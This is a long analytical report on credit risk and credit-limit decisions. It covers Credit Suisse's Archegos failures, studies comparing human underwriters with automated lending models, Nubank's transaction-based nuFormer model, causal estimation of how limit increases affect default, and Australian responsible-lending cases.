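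The bank's contract let it demand more collateral by raising initial margin at three days' notice, without the client's consent, and end the swaps on any day. Until December 2020 it could raise margin the same day, but it gave up that right while moving the swaps to the other subsidiary. But the business regarded a unilateral margin call as a "nuclear" option. The credit risk department could refuse a trade that broke the potential exposure limit, but traders did not check the limit before trading. They relied on the business's risk team, whose head had previously spent years selling the bank's services to Archegos.

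This agency problem is much larger than the one a relationship manager's bonus creates. Archegos brought in about \$16 million of revenue in 2020, and the business expected \$40 million in 2021. The loss was more than 340 times the 2020 revenue, but the business would have noticed immediately if Archegos had left.

### Would an automatic block have prevented the loss?

The bank could have programmed its systems to reject any trade that increased Archegos's risk while the fund was over a limit. The block would have applied from the spring or summer of 2020, long before the danger was greatest. Archegos's positions at the bank grew from about \$9.5 billion on 1 September 2020 to \$21 billion by the following March. Part of that growth came from purchases, and in the last two weeks alone, traders let Archegos add \$1.48 billion of bets on rising prices. A block would have applied even if it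 offended the client, and the business would have had to argue for an exception instead of the credit risk department having to argue for enforcement.

However, a ban on new trades does not reduce the risk from existing ones. The credit risk department noted that potential exposure had risen from about \$30 million in early January to \$529 million in mid-February with little change in Archegos's swap positions. Rising prices had diluted the margin, so the bank would have needed automatic margin calls as well. *Archegos report details margin failings at Credit Suisse*, another Risk.net article, estimates that dynamic margining and a \$150,000 software fix could have saved \$3 billion. That is roughly the sum the stricter rules would have raised in February, so the estimate assumes that Archegos would have paid and that nothing else would have changed. The investigators declined to guess how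 much a different course would have saved.

The unreliable figures are a serious objection to a block. An internal audit in October 2020 found 1,004 open limit breaches in the investment bank's trading business, 824 of which came from market movements rather than new trades. Stopping business with all those clients, some of whom may have been over the limit only because of bad data, would have been costly and might have led managers to switch the block off. A block tied only to potential exposure would also have let Archegos trade freely in early March, when its estimated exposure was near zero. The scenario limit, despite its flaws, would have been a better trigger in this case.

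Forced sales are a harder problem for automatic margin calls. Archegos held similar positions at several other banks. In February 2021 an analyst in the business's risk team warned that if all the banks raised margins at once, they could force Archegos to sell, which would push down the prices of the shares that protected the banks. Automatic calls at every bank could do this. The risk is a strong argument against starting to enforce a limit after a year of ignoring it, but a much weaker one against enforcing it from the beginning, when the positions were smaller. Even in February 2021, Archegos may have been able to pay a large call. It told Credit Suisse that it had \$6.6 billion in cash and spare margin, though the investigators thought it had probably misled the bank about its positions.

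Credit Suisse should have given much less weight to its fear of losing Archegos to a rival. Archegos had said in April 2020 that the bank's margins were "pretty good" compared with those of its other banks, and by October the credit risk department knew that the others already used dynamic margining. If Archegos had left, Credit Suisse would have given up a modest income and avoided most or all of the loss. The financial system would have benefited less, because another bank might then have ended up with the shares.

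The other banks' experience also suggests that automatic margining would not have been enough. Archegos said that Nomura, Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo all used it. Nomura lost about \$2.9 billion, while the other two reported immaterial losses. Blocking new trades early and making margin calls would probably have made Credit Suisse's loss much smaller, but the bank could still have lost money.

An automatic block's effectiveness would also have depended on who could change its settings. Credit Suisse's staff switched to a milder test, moved the swaps to a subsidiary with more room and raised the limits. Each of these changes would have loosened an automatic block just as easily. A limit is binding only if the people who want the trade cannot get it raised. At Credit Suisse, the officer who approved the increases also co-chaired the oversight committee and was chief risk officer of both UK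 subsidiaries.

### What the bank and its supervisors changed

After the default, Credit Suisse chose to escalate limit breaches automatically rather than block them. By July 2021 it was introducing a rule that potential exposure breaches above \$10 million would go to the executive board if staff had not fixed them within five days, and then to the board's risk committee. It also moved 195 clients to dynamic margining in 90 days, compared with four in the seven months before the default, so its slow progress with Archegos was evidently not due to a technical problem.

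In July 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Credit Suisse's two UK subsidiaries £87 million. In its notice, the regulator listed steps the bank could have taken, including raising margin, refusing further large trades and declining to extend old swaps. It also said that banks must have confidence in their risk measures and promptly resolve doubts about them. This would rule out Credit Suisse's habit of keeping a limit in force while disbelieving the risk measure it was based on.

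The Federal Reserve (2023) fined UBS \$268.5 million, a month after UBS bought Credit Suisse. In its order, it criticised Credit Suisse for failing to act although staff had repeatedly warned several levels of management, Investment Executive's *UBS sanctioned for Credit Suisse's Archegos failures* reports. The American and Swiss authorities also required improvements in credit risk management, according to FX News Group's *UBS resolves Credit Suisse regulatory matters related to Archegos*. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended its order on 12 May 2026.

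In December 2024, the Basel Committee's *Final guidelines for counterparty credit risk management* (2024) replaced a text from 1999. The guidelines call on banks to investigate clients when taking them on and throughout the relationship, plan how to reduce exposure, measure and limit it with a wide variety of complementary measures, and govern the process firmly. Using several measures would help when one model's reading is nearly zero three weeks before a default, but a bank also needs a rule for what to do when the measures disagree. In early March 2021, Archegos was inside its potential exposure limit, although it had broken its scenario limit almost every week since July.

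## A United States car lender: applications assigned at random to people or to a machine

Unlike BancaMia, which kept a committee in charge of every loan, a large American car lender let an automated system decide some applications alone. In 2013 it began assigning each application at random either to this system or to a human underwriter, who assesses applications and sets loan terms. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found in *Rise of the Machines* that the system's loans earned 10.2% more profit and defaulted 6.8% less often than the underwriters' loans.

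This evidence concerns approval and pricing, so it bears only indirectly on credit limits. The customer and the car dealer usually decided the loan amount. The lender did restrict loans above a certain percentage of the car's value, and its human underwriters did especially badly on loans just below that cutoff.

### Two million applications

The lender buys loans from car dealers, and most of the borrowers have poor credit. The average interest rate is about 19%, and nearly a quarter of borrowers default. When a customer has chosen a car, the dealer sends the application to several lenders, which bid for the loan. An early draft of the study, *Human vs. Machine* (2020), puts the number of rival bidders at three to ten. The dealer takes the bid that earns it the most, provided the customer will accept it. The underwriter could accept or reject the application and set the interest rate and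 the discount, which is how far below the loan's face value the lender pays the dealer.

The human underwriters and the machine used much the same facts, such as credit score, income, past bankruptcies and the car itself, although dealers sometimes told the underwriters more. They differed mainly in how they used these facts. Jansen and colleagues explain in their online appendix that the underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. The machine predicted default from the same kinds of facts with a fairly simple equation, whose weights were estimated from a regression.

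The often-quoted figure of 140,000 is the number of loans. Jansen and colleagues said in a 2021 presentation that about 2 million applications were randomly assigned. The other applications never became loans because the lender turned them down or lost the auction. The profit gap between people and the machine therefore reflects whom each accepted, what each bid and which auctions each won.

Indarte (2021), a finance economist who discussed the paper at a conference, wanted to see the characteristics of rejected applicants as well, to check that the people and the machine had received similar applications. Indarte also asked for more detail on how the firm made the random draw. Both requests are reasonable, but nothing in the results suggests that the draw went wrong.

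### What the lender gained

Jansen and colleagues measured profit over the life of each loan:

profit ratio = (present value of payments + present value of recoveries after default − initial investment) / initial investment

The initial investment is the amount financed, minus the discount, plus any fee to the dealer. For example, if the lender pays \$17,000 for a loan and collects payments with a present value of \$21,500, the profit ratio is 26.5%. The human underwriters averaged 26.4%, and the machine averaged 2.7 percentage points more, a relative increase of 10.2%. On a \$17,000 investment, the difference is about \$460. The formula leaves out the underwriters' pay, so any saving on wages would be additional.

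Many of the loans were still running when the data ended in July 2019, so Jansen and colleagues estimated their future defaults and recoveries from older loans. The result does not depend on those estimates, because the gap was 2.8 points among loans that had already ended and 2.5 points among the 18,887 loans whose full term fell within the data.

The machine's default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower, even though it charged 0.44 points more interest on average and higher rates make loans harder to repay. The auction is a likely explanation. If a borrower's risk justifies a rate of 22% but the guidelines put that borrower in a 19% tier, a human underwriter bids 19%, beats rivals who bid 21%, and wins a loan that is likely to lose money. The machine bids 22%, loses the auction, and avoids that loan. A bank setting limits for its existing card customers has no such auction, so it shouldn't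 expect the same gain.

### Hard cases and a tempting cutoff

The machine's advantage was largest for the borrowers whom a bank might most want a person to look at. The online appendix divides borrowers into thirds by credit score and by debt relative to income, and gives the machine's extra profit in percentage points:

| | High debt | Medium debt | Low debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low credit score | 5.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
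| Medium credit score | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| High credit score | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

According to the published abstract, people and the machine performed similarly on low-risk, less complex loans, but the table supports a weaker claim, since the machine was still 2.6 points ahead among borrowers with high scores and little debt. Low-risk loans are not always simple. Jansen and colleagues treated a loan as complex if its outcome was hard to predict, which they estimated from forecasting errors on more than 15 years of earlier loans. When they considered complexity and the likelihood of default together, the machine's advantage grew with complexity but not detectably with the likelihood of default, which suggests that people had more trouble with unpredictable borrowers than with those who were plainly bad risks.

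The lender's guidelines also gave underwriters an incentive to keep loans to high-risk borrowers just below 125% of the car's value, because larger loans needed an exception and a higher interest rate. On a \$16,000 car, the threshold was \$20,000. An underwriter could bid competitively at \$19,990 without breaking any rule, but would struggle to win the auction at \$20,010. Human underwriters made an unusually large share of the loans just below the threshold, and those borrowers had weaker credit scores and more past bankruptcies than the human underwriters' other borrowers near it.

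Human-underwritten loans just below the line were 6.5 points more likely to default within three years than other human-underwritten loans of similar relative size. The machine's loans showed no such increase. Its profit advantage was 7.5 points just below the line and 2.3 points in the surrounding range. Jansen and colleagues looked for evidence that people had exaggerated the cars' values to get under the line and found none, so the underwriters seem to have followed the rule as written but defeated its purpose.

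The 125% line is a decision rule much like a bank's cap on a credit limit. Any cap on what staff may approve gives them a reason to put doubtful cases just below it.

### Why people did worst on the hard cases

Lenders that automate credit decisions often still have people review the difficult applications. At American car lenders that use both methods, software approves clean applications, rejects clearly bad ones and sends many of the rest to an analyst. The experiment suggests that this lender would have lost money by dividing the work that way.

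One possible reason is that people cannot weigh so many facts at once. Another possible reason is the agency problem. Indarte notes that the underwriters earned an average of \$41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. An underwriter who won a bad loan collected the contract payment immediately, while the lender bore most of the loss later.

Indarte points out that the two reasons are hard to separate, because complex loans may also be easier to manipulate. If the loans that people crowded under the 125% line were mainly complex ones, the poor results on complex loans would partly reflect incentives. Indarte also suggests checking whether people beat the machine at maximising their own pay, which would mean they were skilled but pursuing the wrong goal. A third explanation, that people were too cautious, fits poorly with the higher default rate on their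 loans.

The results at the line are strong evidence that incentives mattered. But only about one loan in eight was near the line, so those loans cannot account for most of the overall gap. The same incentive may have existed at the edge of every pricing tier.

The tiers are a simpler explanation and deserve more weight. The lender's underwriters worked with tiers, which treat everyone in the same tier alike, while the machine had a more precise tool, an equation that can respond to differences between those borrowers. The lender might have gained much of the 2.7 points by showing underwriters the equation's estimate, but the experiment did not include people who saw a model's recommendation before deciding.

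These underwriters also had little soft information to contribute. They never met the borrower, and anything extra they heard came from a dealer who wanted to sell a car. A BancaMia loan officer who had counted the tables in a restaurant, by contrast, knew something that was not in the file. Indarte therefore asks whether a machine would do worse in small-business lending, where soft information matters more, or in lending where borrowers can more easily choose to default. Car borrowers try hard to keep up the payments because most of them need the car to get to work. Indarte also wonders whether the extra profit would last once rival lenders adopted similar systems.

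### A Chinese lender whose officers chose the amount

Liu's earlier study of small-business lending, *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (2020), is closer to limit-setting. It examined a Chinese lender that charged every borrower about 24% to 25% a year. Managers generally fixed the length of the loan, so after accepting an applicant, a loan officer mainly had to decide how much to lend. The average loan was about 55,000 yuan, or \$8,000.

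The lender assigned applicants to officers at random. Each officer saw 70 recorded facts about the business and its owner, looked at photographs of the premises, and could telephone the borrower, relatives or co-workers. Liu had access to all the recorded facts, which is rare in this kind of research.

Liu trained a model on some of the loans to predict repayment, then used it to reallocate the money lent in the rest. For each month, the model ranked borrowers by risk, and Liu reassigned the actual loan amounts, giving the largest to the safest borrower, the next largest to the second safest, and so on. No borrower got more than they had asked for. The lender would have lent almost exactly the same total, but its profit would have been at least 38% higher.

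The officers made two kinds of mistake. First, they used too little of the file. After Liu split categories such as industry into separate variables, 147 variables helped to predict repayment, but individual officers relied on only 25 to 56. Second, they mostly added up the facts one by one and missed combinations, such as a type of education that matters in one industry but not another.

The other mistake was to overreact to striking bad news, such as a sudden fall in cash flow. Such news was a warning sign, present for 28.1% of borrowers who defaulted and 15.8% of those who repaid. But because most borrowers repaid, many businesses with bad news were still sound, and officers cut their loans too far. A reviewer of credit limits could easily overreact in the same way to one bad month.

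Officers also contributed useful soft information. Liu estimated each officer's use of it as the part of the loan amount that the recorded facts could not explain. Loans tended to be more profitable when an officer had lent more than the file suggested. The striking figures that distorted officers' reading of the file also led them to gather more soft information, presumably by calling to ask about those figures. Liu then trained a model on loans from the officers who were best at gathering soft information, and it outperformed both the officers and the original model.

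The 38% comes from a calculation rather than a trial, since no borrower received the amount the model would have given. Liu assumes that an extra yuan has the same effect on repayment for every borrower and at every loan size, which is a strong assumption when some borrowers would have received several times their actual loan. Even so, the study helps with Indarte's question about mechanism. These officers did not recruit borrowers or bid against rivals, and their bonuses depended on the revenue from their loans. They still misread the borrowers' files, so better incentives alone would probably not have closed the gap at the American lender.

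### When Covid broke the patterns

Both studies used loans made in fairly stable years. A model trained on past borrowers can fail when new borrowers behave differently. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) tested whether human underwriters coped better than automated models with the Covid pandemic. The study used 4.5 million loans for new cars from 2018 to 2022, taken from reports that American car lenders file on loans they have packaged into publicly sold securities. The reports include whether a person or an automated system approved each loan.

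Khoei compared 179,968 loans around three credit-score cutoffs where the share of automated decisions jumps, before and after the pandemic began. At Nissan's lending arm, the share jumps by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. At Volkswagen's, it jumps by 20 points at 660 and 24 points at 700. Lenders don't normally choose between people and software at random, but the cutoffs come close to random assignment because borrowers just above and just below them should be nearly alike, apart from who or what assessed them.

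Khoei found no significant difference in defaults between automated and human decisions before Covid. Afterwards, the one-year default rate on automated loans rose by 3.6 percentage points relative to loans approved by people, the two-year rate by 9.1 points and the three-year rate by 14.3 points. The gap later narrowed, which Khoei attributes to lenders updating their models.

The direction of these results is plausible, but their size is not, because a 9.1-point deterioration is very hard to reconcile with how few loans defaulted. Only 2.7% of all the loans around the cutoffs defaulted within three years. Khoei's averages also imply that defaults within two years fell from about 2.1% of the loans made before the pandemic to about 0.6% of those made after it began, probably in part because of government support.

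The estimates are large partly because of the method. With controls, crossing a cutoff after the pandemic began raised the chance of an automated decision by only 5.6 percentage points. Khoei's method in effect divides the change in defaults at the cutoff by that 5.6%, so an estimate of 14.3 points corresponds to a change at the cutoff of about 0.8 points. The method also multiplies any difference in defaults at the cutoff that automation did not cause by about 18.

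Khoei's estimates for loan terms have the same problem. They imply that automated loans became about 69% larger relative to human ones. Khoei interprets this as people sensibly cutting the amounts they lent while the software kept lending as before. This would be useful evidence for setting limits, but the July 2025 draft of *When Models Fail* found no change in loan amounts. The draft used 13,924 loans and a shorter period, and put the three-year deterioration at 6.3 points instead of 14.3. The estimates vary too much with the sample to establish how large the damage was.

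Khoei also compared whole lenders. Fully automated lenders' one-year default rate worsened by 1.2 points, and their three-year rate by 2.6 points, relative to mixed lenders, which used both methods. The difference was largest among borrowers with low credit scores. But before Covid, only 0.4% of the fully automated lenders' loans defaulted within a year, compared with 2.5% at the mixed lenders. When government support reduced defaults, the mixed lenders' rate could therefore fall by more, while the fully automated lenders' rate could not fall by more than 0.4 points. Khoei adjusts for credit score and income in each period, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

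Khoei suggests that the underwriters noticed which industries were laying off staff and realised that payment holidays had inflated credit scores. This is believable, but the data record only their decisions, not their reasons. Khoei's study moderately supports the idea that people adapted faster, but gives very little guidance on how much this was worth.

### Normal times and shocks

In normal times, a bank should be willing to let a model decide many of the cases it now considers too hard for a model. Staff are more useful when the file leaves out something important that they could find out. For example, the model may be suited to a borrower whose record is complicated but complete, but an unexplained fall in cash flow may be worth a telephone call.

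A shock makes the whole file less informative, even for borrowers who look simple. Khoei points out that lenders cannot retrain a model until they have seen how new borrowers repay. But they can change its decision rules much sooner, by lowering a cap or excluding an industry. That takes a few people with authority over the policy, not an underwriter for every application. Khoei's results cannot show whether the mixed lenders benefited from individual judgement or from stricter instructions to their staff.

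Neither study compared people with a machine on hard cases during a shock. The experiment's data ended before Covid, and Khoei's three cutoffs are at fairly good credit scores. The gain from automation in stable years is much better established than the loss in a crisis, so the risk of a shock is a weak reason to keep people deciding every case. It is a better reason to keep some experienced staff, since lenders had trouble adding underwriters quickly during the pandemic, as Khoei notes.

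A bank could keep those staff in practice by continuing to send them a small random share of applications, as the car lender did with half of its applications. The bank would also learn, though slowly, whether the model still did better than the staff. In the car lender's early results, loans handled by people and by the machine had similar default rates for the first 18 months, and a gap appeared only at 24 months.

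## Nubank: card limit increases decided by a model

The car lender's machine made one decision about each loan, but a card issuer can revisit a customer's limit for years. Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank without branches, uses a model in these decisions for more than 100 million people. Nubank has probably delegated more of the decision on limit increases to a model than any other bank that publishes details, though most public information about the results comes from Nubank itself.

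Nubank started in 2013, and its first product was a credit card, whereas most digital banks began with payments or savings. By the end of September 2026 it had 142.6 million customers, nearly 120 million of them in Brazil, according to C-Level Folha's *Nubank vê lucro crescer para R\$ 1,1 bilhão puxado por cartão* (2026). SmartArena's *Nu Holdings vykázala za tretí štvrťrok 2026 zisk 1,1 miliardy dolárov* (2026) reports that customers owed the bank \$41.6 billion, including \$27.2 billion on cards.

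Nubank raises a customer's card limit gradually as it learns how they use the account and what they can repay, a policy it calls "low and grow". It therefore makes much of the lending decision after the customer has joined. By May 2026 the bank had built 17 generations of models for limit increases and 10 for taking on new customers.

### How nuFormer reads a customer's transactions

Banks usually summarise a customer's transactions before entering them into a model. Staff might calculate average spending over three months and feed it, with other figures, into a model built from decision trees. The summary loses the order of the transactions and most of the wording on the statement. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes Nubank's alternative, nuFormer, which learns from the transactions themselves. It is a transformer, the type of neural network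 behind chatbots.

Nubank first turns each transaction into tokens, the units the network reads. A supermarket purchase on Friday 13 March becomes one token for money going out, one for the size of the payment (out of 21 ranges), and one each for the month, the day and the weekday. A few more tokens cover the description. This takes about 14 tokens, compared with about 55 if everything were written out as text. Since the network reads at most 2,048 tokens, it can take in nearly 150 transactions instead of 37.

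Nubank then trains the network to predict the next token in customers' histories, much as developers train a chatbot to predict the next piece of text. This training needs no information about defaults, and it gives the network a compact numerical description of how each customer handles money.

Nubank then trains the network on credit risk, using 203 million past records labeled by whether the customer was 65 days late on a payment six months later. A second network processes 291 conventional facts, such as credit bureau scores. Nubank trains the two networks together so that each can adjust to the other.

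Braithwaite and colleagues measured the improvement by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who repays. nuFormer's AUC was 1.25% higher than that of the bank's existing model, a gain they describe as three times the usual one from a successful upgrade. Training the two networks separately reduced the gain to 0.97%. In a smaller test, a model using only conventional credit data did better than one using only transactions, so nuFormer supplements that data rather than replacing it.

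The bank scores its whole customer base every day, in about five hours on 60 specialised chips. By August 2026, Nubank was using nuFormer for cards in Brazil and Mexico and for unsecured loans in Brazil, and a newer generation of the model could process four times as much history. Other banks are building similar systems. *PRAGMA* (2026) describes a model from the digital bank Revolut that also learns from customers' banking histories, but its published results come from tests on past data, not live decisions.

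### Nubank's figures and the latest late payments

Nubank (2026) announced in May that nuFormer had reduced risk by 70% "for an equivalent population" compared with previous generations. It also reported that its share of Brazilian card spending had risen by half a percentage point in the last quarter of 2025, the largest gain by any issuer in a decade according to its own data. Write-offs (debts the bank no longer expects to collect) had stayed at 2.8% to 2.9% of its lending. Customers had \$11 billion in unused limits.

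The 70% figure is hard to reconcile with a 1.25% gain in AUC. Suppose that 5% of customers default, that the old model had an AUC of 0.80, and that the scores of defaulters and other customers follow bell curves of equal width. The new model's AUC would then be 0.81. If the bank raised limits for the half of its customers that the model ranked safest, switching to the new model would reduce defaults in that half by about 8%. The 70% may come from a later version of nuFormer, a comparison with much older models, or a narrower group of customers. Nubank doesn't define "risk" or "equivalent population", so outsiders cannot check the figure.

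Growth makes Nubank's write-off rate look better. New lending enters the total immediately, but a bank writes off a debt only months after the customer stops paying. Nubank's lending grew by about 40% during 2025. If all the debts it wrote off at the end of the year came from the previous year's smaller total, those write-offs, which were 2.85% of current lending, would be about 4% of the lending that produced them. Steady growth would not hide a worsening trend, however, so the stable rate is still some evidence that losses were not getting worse.

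At the end of September 2026, 7.3% of Nubank's lending was more than 90 days late, up from 6.9% in June and 6.7% a year earlier. The share between 15 and 90 days late, an earlier warning sign, rose from 4.8% to 4.9% over the quarter. These figures cover personal loans as well as cards, and they don't separate out customers whose limits the bank had raised.

Nubank had chosen to take some of this risk. *Nu Holdings Ltd. Reports Second Quarter 2026 Financial Results* (2026) described "intentional expansions into higher-risk, higher-return segments". This seems to conflict with the bank's statement in May that it was using better predictions to identify customers more accurately, not to lower its standards. Both could be true if "standards" means the return it requires for a given risk.

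The bank also reported that serious lateness had fallen in every income band since July 2025. The overall ratio could still rise if the bank lent more to the bands where people pay late more often. Slower growth would also have pushed the ratio up. Nubank's lending grew by 42% in the year to September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nubank Says AI Helped the Firm Boost Clients' Credit-Card Limits* (2025), and by 33% in the following year.

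The rise in late payments is therefore weak evidence against nuFormer. A lender can use a better model to lose less on the same lending or to lend more at the same risk, and Nubank seems to have done a good deal of the latter. Its chief financial officer said in November 2025 that better underwriting could help the bank grow faster.

### Oversight of the model

Nubank says its staff review more than 1,000 "risk-monitoring artifacts" every week. It does not explain the term, which presumably covers charts, tables and alerts. At ten minutes each, 1,000 items would take about 170 hours, or the working week of four or five people. That workload is manageable, but the value of the reviews depends on what staff can do when a chart looks wrong, which Nubank has not described.

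The technical paper describes the automated checks in more detail. The bank compares recent data with the training data, looking at single fields such as amounts and broader habits such as how often customers spend. It also compares current records with old snapshots, which revealed that early repayments of buy-now-pay-later purchases were changing the dates on past transactions, so the model was in effect learning from information that nobody would have had at the time. Such an error makes a model perform better in tests than it will in use, and a person reviewing one customer's limit would almost certainly have missed it.

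All of this is portfolio monitoring. Neither the May announcement nor the technical paper mentions case review of limit increases. Nubank does not say in either document how many increases a person examines, whether staff can override the model, what happens when a customer disputes a limit, or how much credit the model may add in a month. It may have procedures for all of these. Examining a random 1% of 100 million customers once a year, at 15 minutes each, would take about 140 full-time staff, which a bank with more than 9,500 employees could afford.

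### When the increase causes the default

nuFormer predicts whether a customer will default if the bank raises the limit. The bank also needs to know whether the same customer would have defaulted without the increase. Nubank evidently knows this, since its lead data scientist Daniela Canuta gave a talk on limit increases that covered causality as well as prediction.

A higher limit can cause a default in a straightforward way. The customer borrows more, the monthly payments grow, and a lost job or a medical bill that was once manageable no longer is. In the earlier example, a bank considered raising a limit from 2,000 to 3,000 and assumed that the probability of default would stay at 4%. If the increase lifts it to 6%, the gain becomes a loss:

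| | Old limit | New limit, risk unchanged | New limit, risk rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of default | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Amount owed at default | 1,600 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Expected loss | 48 | 72 | 108 |
| Extra income | – | 36 | 36 |
| Net result of the increase | – | +12 | −24 |

The expected loss rises by 60. Of this, 24 comes from lending more at the old level of risk. Another 24 comes from the 1,600 that the customer might have owed anyway, because that debt is now riskier. The remaining 12 comes from the added risk on the new debt.

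A model that predicts only default after the increase can't show this. A second customer might have a 6% probability of default at either limit. Such a model would give both customers 6%, but the second customer's expected loss would rise only from 72 to 108, and the extra income would exactly cover that rise. The bank would lose 24 on the first customer and break even on the second.

### Measuring the effect with a random trial

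The most reliable way to estimate the effect is to choose at random which qualifying customers get an increase. The two groups should otherwise be alike, so any difference in their default rates comes from the limit.

Such a trial would need roughly 15,000 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the default rate from 4% to 4.67%, the break-even point in the example. If the true default rate with higher limits were 6%, the trial would cost the bank about 360,000, and about 300 customers would default who otherwise would not have. The money is trivial for a bank of Nubank's size. The extra defaults are a more serious objection, though a bank that raises everyone's limit without a trial may cause many more without ever finding out.

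Researchers at the Chinese company Didi Chuxing worked on a personal-loan platform with over 2 million users. In *Multi-Treatment-DML*, they argue that lenders often cannot run randomized trials because the financial risk is high and the results take a long time to arrive. The researchers therefore estimate the effect from loans already made.

### Double machine learning

Lenders give high limits to people they already consider safe, so a simple comparison of past loans might make high limits appear to prevent default. Double machine learning is meant to remove this bias by using the part of each limit that the customer's characteristics do not explain.

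One model predicts the limit that each customer would normally receive, and another predicts the outcome, such as default. The lender then checks whether customers who received more than predicted also defaulted more than predicted. In the simplest version:

effect of the limit = Σ (T − T̂)(Y − Ŷ) / Σ (T − T̂)²

Here T is the actual limit, T̂ is the predicted limit, Y is the outcome and Ŷ is the predicted outcome. Suppose a group of similar customers has a predicted limit of 2,500 and a predicted default rate of 5%. Half of them received 3,000, and 6% of that half defaulted. The other half received 2,000, and 4% defaulted. A limit 500 above the prediction goes with a default rate one percentage point above the prediction, so the estimated effect is two points for every 1,000, as in the table.

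To stop the models from memorising the data, the lender fits them on one half of the records and estimates the effect on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the results. The Didi researchers extended the method to handle the limit, interest rate and loan length together, since a lender may change all three at once. They also let the effect vary by customer.

In the data, risk rose faster for middling borrowers than for strong ones as limits increased, so a lender should be more cautious about raising middling borrowers' limits than their current default rates suggest. These may well be the customers a bank most wants to reach when it expands into riskier segments.

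The researchers built into their model the straight-line relationship between limit and risk that they cite as evidence of having removed the bias. They also ruled out any effect below zero, so the data could not have shown a curve or a fall in risk. Only the difference in steepness between the two groups came from the data. The real effect might be small up to some limit and then grow quickly, which would matter a great deal to anyone setting a cap.

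Double machine learning also assumes that the data include everything that influenced both the limit and the outcome. The Didi researchers say that lenders rely partly on characteristics missing from the data. If a loan officer gave a higher limit after a reassuring phone call, the method would wrongly attribute the good result to the limit.

Automation helps with this problem, because a bank that lets a model set limits can record every fact the model used. But if fixed rules determine the limit completely, two customers with the same record always receive the same limit, so T − T̂ is zero and the bank has nothing to compare. Replacing one generation of the model with the next creates some variation, and deliberately randomizing limits creates more. The Didi researchers' system reserves a share of its decisions for exploration, which allows a little of the experimenting they had called infeasible.

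In live tests, the Didi researchers' approach earned 10% more profit than the existing strategy. That gain reflects the choice of interest rate and loan length as well as the limit. The system aimed to maximise value over three months, which is too short to capture many of the defaults that a higher limit might cause. However, the researchers report that the advantage grew over longer periods.

### Errors that take months to appear

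Nubank waits six months for the outcome of each limit increase, so under a policy of gradual increases it could raise a customer's limit several times before learning whether the first increase was a mistake.

The delay also prevented the bank from comparing every version of nuFormer in live trials, according to Braithwaite and colleagues. They report instead that the deployed model improved a "long-term surrogate metric" by 32%, but they do not define the metric. The model also kept its advantage over the old one when they tested it on data from the six months after the training period.

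That check is useful, but AUC measures only whether a model ranks customers in the right order. Suppose a model gives two groups default probabilities of 4% and 8%, and a recession raises the true figures to 6% and 12%. The ranking is still correct, but expected losses are 50% higher than the bank calculated. The right limit depends on the level of risk, and the bank may not learn that the level has changed until customers start missing payments. Monitoring the model's inputs helps if customers' spending changes before they miss payments.

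A recession would also make the unused limits riskier. The example assumes that customers owe 80% of their limit when they default. If people who lose their jobs use all of it, the expected loss on a limit of 3,000 rises from 72 to 90, even if the probability of default stays at 4%. Across Nubank's \$11 billion of unused limits, that would add to losses just as more customers were defaulting.

Limits that are too low may never show up as errors. The customer cannot default on credit that the bank did not offer, so the bank sees a good repayment record and no sign of the income it missed. A complaint or a randomly assigned limit increase might reveal the mistake.

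### Whether cardholders benefit

Economists have studied how people use higher credit limits more than whether those limits leave them better off. *Distribution-valued Causal Machine Learning* reviews some of this work. Gross and Souleles found that higher limits tend to raise spending, especially among people close to their old limit. Aydin found in an experiment that newly available credit led to sharp and lasting increases in spending.

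There are two explanations for this. In standard economic theory, people plan their spending around lifetime income, so a higher limit should have little effect unless they had been unable to borrow as much as they needed. An increase helps these people, for example by letting them replace a broken fridge before payday. Soman and Cheema instead suggest that people take a generous limit as a sign that they can afford to spend more. Financially inexperienced customers may even read it as a forecast of their future income, and could easily end up with debts they regret.

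Spending data alone cannot show which explanation is right. On the online retail platform studied in *Distribution-valued Causal Machine Learning*, higher limits led people mainly to buy more expensive things. The paper describes these purchases as discretionary, but expensive purchases can also be necessities, such as a fridge. A better test would follow customers who received increases at random and compare their total debts, missed bills and defaults with everyone else's over several years.

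Nubank (2026) argues that nuFormer's precision lets it lend safely to people whom cruder models would exclude, and calls this "inclusion and profitability in one move". This is plausible for people who are safer than their conventional credit record suggests. But an increase can be profitable for the bank and still harm some of the people who receive it. If the increase in the example raises the probability of default from 4% to 4.5%, the expected loss rises by 33 and the bank still gains 3. Across a million customers, this would earn the bank 3 million and cause 5,000 additional defaults.

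Nubank does offer customers some protection. It says it helps those in difficulty renegotiate their debts according to what they can pay. Nubank (2025) also lets customers raise their card limit by setting aside savings as security, though this protects the bank more than the customer, who could lose the savings. A rule that blocked any increase expected to raise a customer's probability of default by more than a set amount, even if the increase was profitable, would protect customers more directly. To apply such a rule, the bank would need to estimate how the limit itself affects default, and Nubank has published no such estimate for its customers.

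## Australian banks and Apple Card: wrong or disputed limits and who answered for them

Under Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009, a lender must not raise a customer's limit if the customer could repay only with substantial hardship, or if the increase does not meet the customer's requirements and objectives, even if the bank would profit. The lender must first make reasonable inquiries and take reasonable steps to verify the customer's finances. These duties fall on the licensed lender, whether a person or a program does the assessment.

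The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the financial regulator, took up three cases of this kind with two of the country's largest banks. In March 2018 a royal commission, a public inquiry into misconduct in the finance industry, heard evidence about all three.

### Westpac did not ask about income

From September 2012 to December 2014, Westpac relied on an automated process to decide whether a higher card limit was suitable for a customer, without asking customers about their job, income or debts to other lenders. Banking Day's *Profit motive trumped compliance at Westpac* (2018) reports these details from the closing submissions of Rowena Orr, the senior barrister assisting the royal commission. The case covered more than 180,000 increases.

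Orr also argued that Westpac had known since September 2012 that ASIC expected it to ask about employment and income, and had ignored this until late 2014. Westpac's bonus scheme rewarded bankers for the volume of limit increases. These were a barrister's submissions, not the commission's findings, but they describe a familiar agency problem.

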